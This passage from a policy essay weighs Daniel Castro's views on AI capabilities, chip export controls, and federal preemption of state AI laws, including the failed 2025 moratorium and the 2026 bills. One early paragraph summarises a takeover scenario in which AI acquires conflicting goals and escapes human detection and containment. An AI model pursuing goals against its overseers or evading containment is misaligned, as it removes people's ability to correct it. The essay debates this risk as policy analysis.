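Castro's list of what AI could not do is out of date, at least on reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). AI is also doing some of the work of building AI, as Amodei expected. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Castro's second doubt has held up better than his first, because neither result shows that a lead in AI would last or bring military dominance.

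His own position has shifted too. In ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (December 2025), he argued that calls for a ban rested on speculation, and he favored monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems instead. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026), he acknowledged that AI had advanced "remarkably quickly" and could do impressive professional and scientific work. He still pointed to the limits of self-driving cars and household robots, but wrote that these limits did not make superintelligence "impossible or distant."

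By then, Castro mainly doubted that AI would cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Castro replied that there was no empirical basis for such a number. For that to happen, AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, and gain enough autonomy and resources to pursue them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers had demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, he wrote, but there was little evidence that the whole sequence would occur in the real world.

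Castro is right that there is no record of past cases from which to calculate 10 percent. But without one, it is also hard to show that the risk is small. He compared the worry about AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists could answer that fear with evidence that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. AI researchers have no comparable natural experiment.

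### Are the chip controls backfiring?

Castro's claim that China is building its own chip industry has good support. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reported that China's share of the world memory chip market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years, despite growing restrictions. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That fits Omaar's point about inference, but it does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training the most advanced models, which takes far more computing power.

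Castro wrote in June that China had an enormous amount of computing capacity, much of it unused, but the evidence here is less favorable to him. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI compared two sites rather than two countries, but it also found that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips are less energy-efficient. China still seems to be short of good chips, which is the aim of the export controls.

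It is harder to say how much the controls caused either result. Castro noted that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington eases the rules. If so, lifting the controls now might not win back many customers, and some of Huawei's growth might have happened anyway.

Much therefore depends on how valuable a delay is. A few years' head start could be very valuable if the most important advances in AI come in the next few years, but it would not justify creating a permanent competitor to Nvidia if AI changes slowly over decades. In February 2025, Castro could cite his doubts about near-term superintelligence as a reason to prefer market share. He has since softened those doubts, but he did not reconsider the value of a delay in his June op-ed.

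## Why did Castro want to stop states from regulating AI, and do his arguments hold?

Castro thought that fifty sets of state rules would make AI more expensive to build and sell, and that only Congress should regulate how companies develop it. In 2025 he backed a measure that went further, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing nearly all state laws aimed at AI. His case for national rules on developing AI models is fairly strong, but his case for stopping the states before Congress had written any is much weaker.

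### The moratorium and its defeat

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, after exempting state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported. Kohler (2025) explained in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* that the bill also exempted generally applicable laws and laws meant to help AI spread.

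In their June 5 version, Senate Republicans replaced the ban with a condition on $500 million in new broadband funds, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. A state that accepted the money would have to pause its AI rules. Negotiators later cut the pause from ten years to five, according to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's sponsor, and then backed out. She worried that it would invalidate her state's law against unauthorized digital copies of people, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). Other Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, Axios (2025) reported.

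On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed.

In his statement for ITIF, Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" and urged Congress to take up the moratorium again as a standalone measure. That would have been harder to pass, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while a standalone bill has to survive a filibuster. Bullock calculated that Republicans would need seven Democratic votes.

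### Counting bills and counting laws

In *Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws* (May 2025), Castro cited more than 450 state AI bills in 2023 and more than 550 by March 2025. He argued that companies would have to follow dozens of changing standards for testing, deploying and labeling AI.

Castro's figures count bills introduced, most of which never become law. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 635 AI bills introduced in 2024 and 99 enacted, or about one in six. States had enacted 136 more by late November 2025, but 110 of those imposed no requirements on private companies that develop or use AI. They covered subjects such as deepfakes and the government's own use of AI. Most of the other 26 were narrow, including rules for chatbots that present themselves as healthcare professionals.

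Companies only have to comply with bills that become law, so Castro's numbers overstate the burden. They are more relevant to his argument that hundreds of bills spread a small number of AI experts too thin, because a researcher who helps a legislature with a bill spends the time whether or not it passes.

Even a single state law could be costly if it affected products nationwide. Castro's example was Colorado's AI Act, which covers systems used in decisions about things like jobs, housing and healthcare. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) agreed that the act significantly expanded regulation. But no other state had followed Colorado. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own before passing it. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred.

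They also thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development. Developers spend heavily up front and sell much the same model everywhere, so uniform rules save them more than local rules would benefit customers. This supports Castro on model development, but the moratorium covered far more.

Castro's argument about China has a similar limit. He contrasted fragmented American rules with China's single national strategy, but he acknowledged in November that China regulates AI too. The comparison supports passing a national law in Congress, but it does little to justify blocking state laws for ten years without one.

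Castro had a stronger argument when he said that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, which includes AI services sold online. But Congress may not be able to block state laws without setting rules of its own. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates private conduct there.

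### Did the moratorium belong in a budget bill?

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. Castro argued on May 30, 2025, that the moratorium belonged in the bill because the House also wanted to spend $500 million on modernizing federal computer systems with commercial AI. This money was separate from the Senate's broadband funding. He wrote that if state laws shrank the market for AI products, those products would cost more and federal agencies would have fewer good ones to choose from.

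His reasoning depends on average cost. An AI system is expensive to develop but cheap to provide to one more user, so the cost per user falls as the number of users rises. Suppose a system costs $100 million to develop and $1 per user to run:

- With 10 million users, the average cost is $10 + $1 = $11.
- With 8 million users, it is $12.50 + $1 = $13.50.

Losing a fifth of its users raises the company's average cost by 23 percent. The arithmetic is right, but Castro gave no evidence that state laws shrink the market that much. California and Texas together have about a fifth of the US population, so a company with evenly spread customers would have to leave both states to lose that many users. If it left only Colorado, which has less than 2 percent of the population, its average cost would rise by about 20 cents.

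Most companies would probably stay and comply, so their market would stay the same size but their fixed costs would rise. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 50 cents per user for a company with 10 million users, and $5 per user for a startup with one million. So compliance costs may be a problem for small companies even if none of them leaves a state.

Castro's examples don't fill the gap. He noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs buys medical AI from companies in California and Colorado, but did not identify a product that had become more expensive or a vendor that had left a state. He also argued that face recognition at airports had improved because developers had a unified national market. However, the technology improved even though Illinois has restricted companies' collection of face scans since 2008.

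Even good evidence of higher costs might not have satisfied the Byrd Rule, because the moratorium's main purpose was to limit regulation. Fung (2025) argued for a pause in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, but opposed putting it in a budget bill.

### The missing federal law

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected that the bill would block state laws without replacing them. In a letter quoted in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* (Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph, 2025), they wrote that this would leave Americans "entirely unprotected from the potential harms of AI."

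Castro replied in his fifteen answers that existing law already covers many harms. A company that discriminates breaks the law whether it decides with "AI, Excel, or a dartboard." He is right that people would have kept some protection, because the House had exempted generally applicable laws from the moratorium. But those laws don't create new duties to disclose information, such as the safety reporting that California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires from developers of the most advanced models. Castro had wanted the federal government to track AI incidents, but the moratorium would have blocked state reporting rules without creating a federal system.

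Castro also compared AI to aviation, where nobody wants the rules to change when a plane crosses a state line. Bullock pointed out that preemption has been much narrower in that industry. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and also cut federal rules. It left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licenses. The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state laws aimed at a technology still in its early years, a step Bullock called "completely unprecedented."

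Castro replied that preemption had to come first. As long as states can regulate AI, he argued, advocates of strict rules have "zero incentive" to compromise in Congress, because they can take their bills to the friendliest state legislature. Fung offers some support from the history of privacy law. Dozens of states passed privacy laws while Congress stalled, and federal bills then failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because members of Congress defended their own states' laws.

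But industry also needs a reason to compromise, and a moratorium would give it most of what it wants without requiring concessions. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually acts when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. Carmakers, for example, called for national emissions standards only after New York and Pennsylvania began considering rules like California's. Congress seems to have its best opportunity after state laws have started to conflict but before they are entrenched. Castro was therefore right to worry about waiting too long, but he shouldn't have treated state laws only as an obstacle to a federal bargain.

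### Speed, large companies and the ten years

Rotenberg and colleagues argued that states often act when Congress stalls. Castro answered that panic was the greater danger, and pointed to the European Union, which was already trying to undo parts of its AI law before they took full effect. Colorado's decision to delay its AI law after the governor expressed doubts also supports his argument.

However, Castro's favorite example of good federal legislation weakens his case for a moratorium on state laws. The Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it illegal to knowingly share AI-generated sexual abuse material. Fu and Phillips-Robins noted that in 2024 alone, twenty-two states passed laws against using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images. Under a moratorium, victims might have had to wait for Congress, at least where the state laws carried no criminal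 penalties.

Critics also said that large companies would gain most. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Both companies are ITIF donors. Castro conceded that "Big Tech benefits" but argued that startups would benefit more, because large companies can afford hundreds of lawyers. The $5 million example above supports him on laws that apply to every company, but blocking laws aimed at large developers, such as SB 53, mainly helps those developers.

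Castro did not defend the ten-year term in any of his fifteen answers. In May 2025, he had called the moratorium a "critical pause" that would give policymakers time to study AI and write national rules. That explains why he wanted a pause, but not why it should last until 2035. Fung's alternative was a three-year pause, passed as an ordinary bill, while Congress wrote a comprehensive law. It would have met Castro's stated goal and put more pressure on Congress to finish.

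### Was the House text broader than Castro's own rule?

In November 2025, Castro proposed letting states regulate how people use AI, including in schools and police departments, but not how companies develop it. He wrote that states similarly require bicyclists to wear helmets but don't regulate the design of bicycles.

The House text was broader than this, because it covered AI systems as well as models and made no distinction between use and development. The moratorium would probably have blocked a state law limiting how police use commercial face recognition software, unless the law carried criminal penalties, because a law that singles out AI is not generally applicable. Seventeen states had passed laws in 2024 on AI in political advertising, and many of those would have faced the same problem. In his first May article, Castro had called election communications an appropriate subject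 for states.

Neither Castro's May 30 article nor his July statement asked Congress to narrow the bill. He may have supported it as imperfect but the best one available. Lawyers also disputed its exact scope, and a court might have read the phrase about interstate commerce narrowly.

Castro's position may have shifted. In May he wanted Congress to override broad state requirements on the "development and use" of AI, but by November he was willing to let states regulate its uses. His later position is easier to defend, but it would protect part of the Colorado law he criticized, because that law also covers companies that use AI to make decisions about people.

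### From funding pressure to a request for legislation

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was milder than the moratorium. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, but said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins described this as a more limited version of preemption. Castro doesn't discuss the measure in his published statements on state laws.

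In November, House leaders planned to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and a draft executive order on state laws circulated in Washington. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech." MultiState noted that Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had supported the summer's moratorium even though he had signed his state's AI Act.

Trump signed the order in December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list could lose broadband funds. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state law, and called for recommendations for a federal bill.

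Castro called the order "prudent and justified" because Congress had failed to act. He liked that officials would judge state laws on their merits, and he praised the exceptions for child safety and state procurement. But those exceptions applied only to the proposed federal bill, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

Castro also conceded that "executive action alone cannot resolve the issue," and later delays supported his view. By June 2026, only the Justice Department had met its deadline, Andy Jung wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The Commerce Department had not published its list, and the FTC had not issued its statement.

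The order had one clear success. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act on April 9, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a court blocked the law three days later. Legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The lawsuit probably sped up that change, but Polis had been trying to amend the law since 2025. As noted in the WLF commentary, lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and the government must prove that each is unlawful.

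On March 20, 2026, the White House published its framework for a federal law, which asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." Castro considered this the framework's most important recommendation, though he wanted states to keep enforcing generally applicable laws. He also approved of giving parents controls instead of requiring sweeping age checks, and of letting courts decide whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

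### Where the federal bills stand

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that broadly overrides state AI laws. The main proposals this year differ in how much they would override:

| Proposal | Date | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft | March 2026 | Overrides laws that conflict with the bill |
| Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a House draft | June 2026 | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
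| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House | July 2026 | Sets one national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' draft | September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws |

GAAIA, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came closest to Castro's November rule. It would have left states free to enforce generally applicable laws and to regulate the use of AI. Its preemption of state laws would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), the same length as Fung's proposed pause. But the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft as a basis for talks, and Anthropic argued that any preemption should be narrow.

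The sponsors then reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and narrowed its preemption of state law, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, they would get a single national standard for those duties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

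The Senate draft would require more of companies. It combines preemption with a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

These negotiations count against Castro's claim that nobody would bargain until Congress had stopped the states. Members of both parties began to bargain while states could still pass laws, and some cited the risk of a patchwork of state laws as a reason to act. In 2025 companies would have received preemption without accepting any new federal duties, but the 2026 bills attach audits, incident reporting or even the power to stop a release.

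Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), which predicts that the patchwork of state AI laws will continue but sees a chance of a federal standard. Trump could also veto any bill, as Londono noted for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
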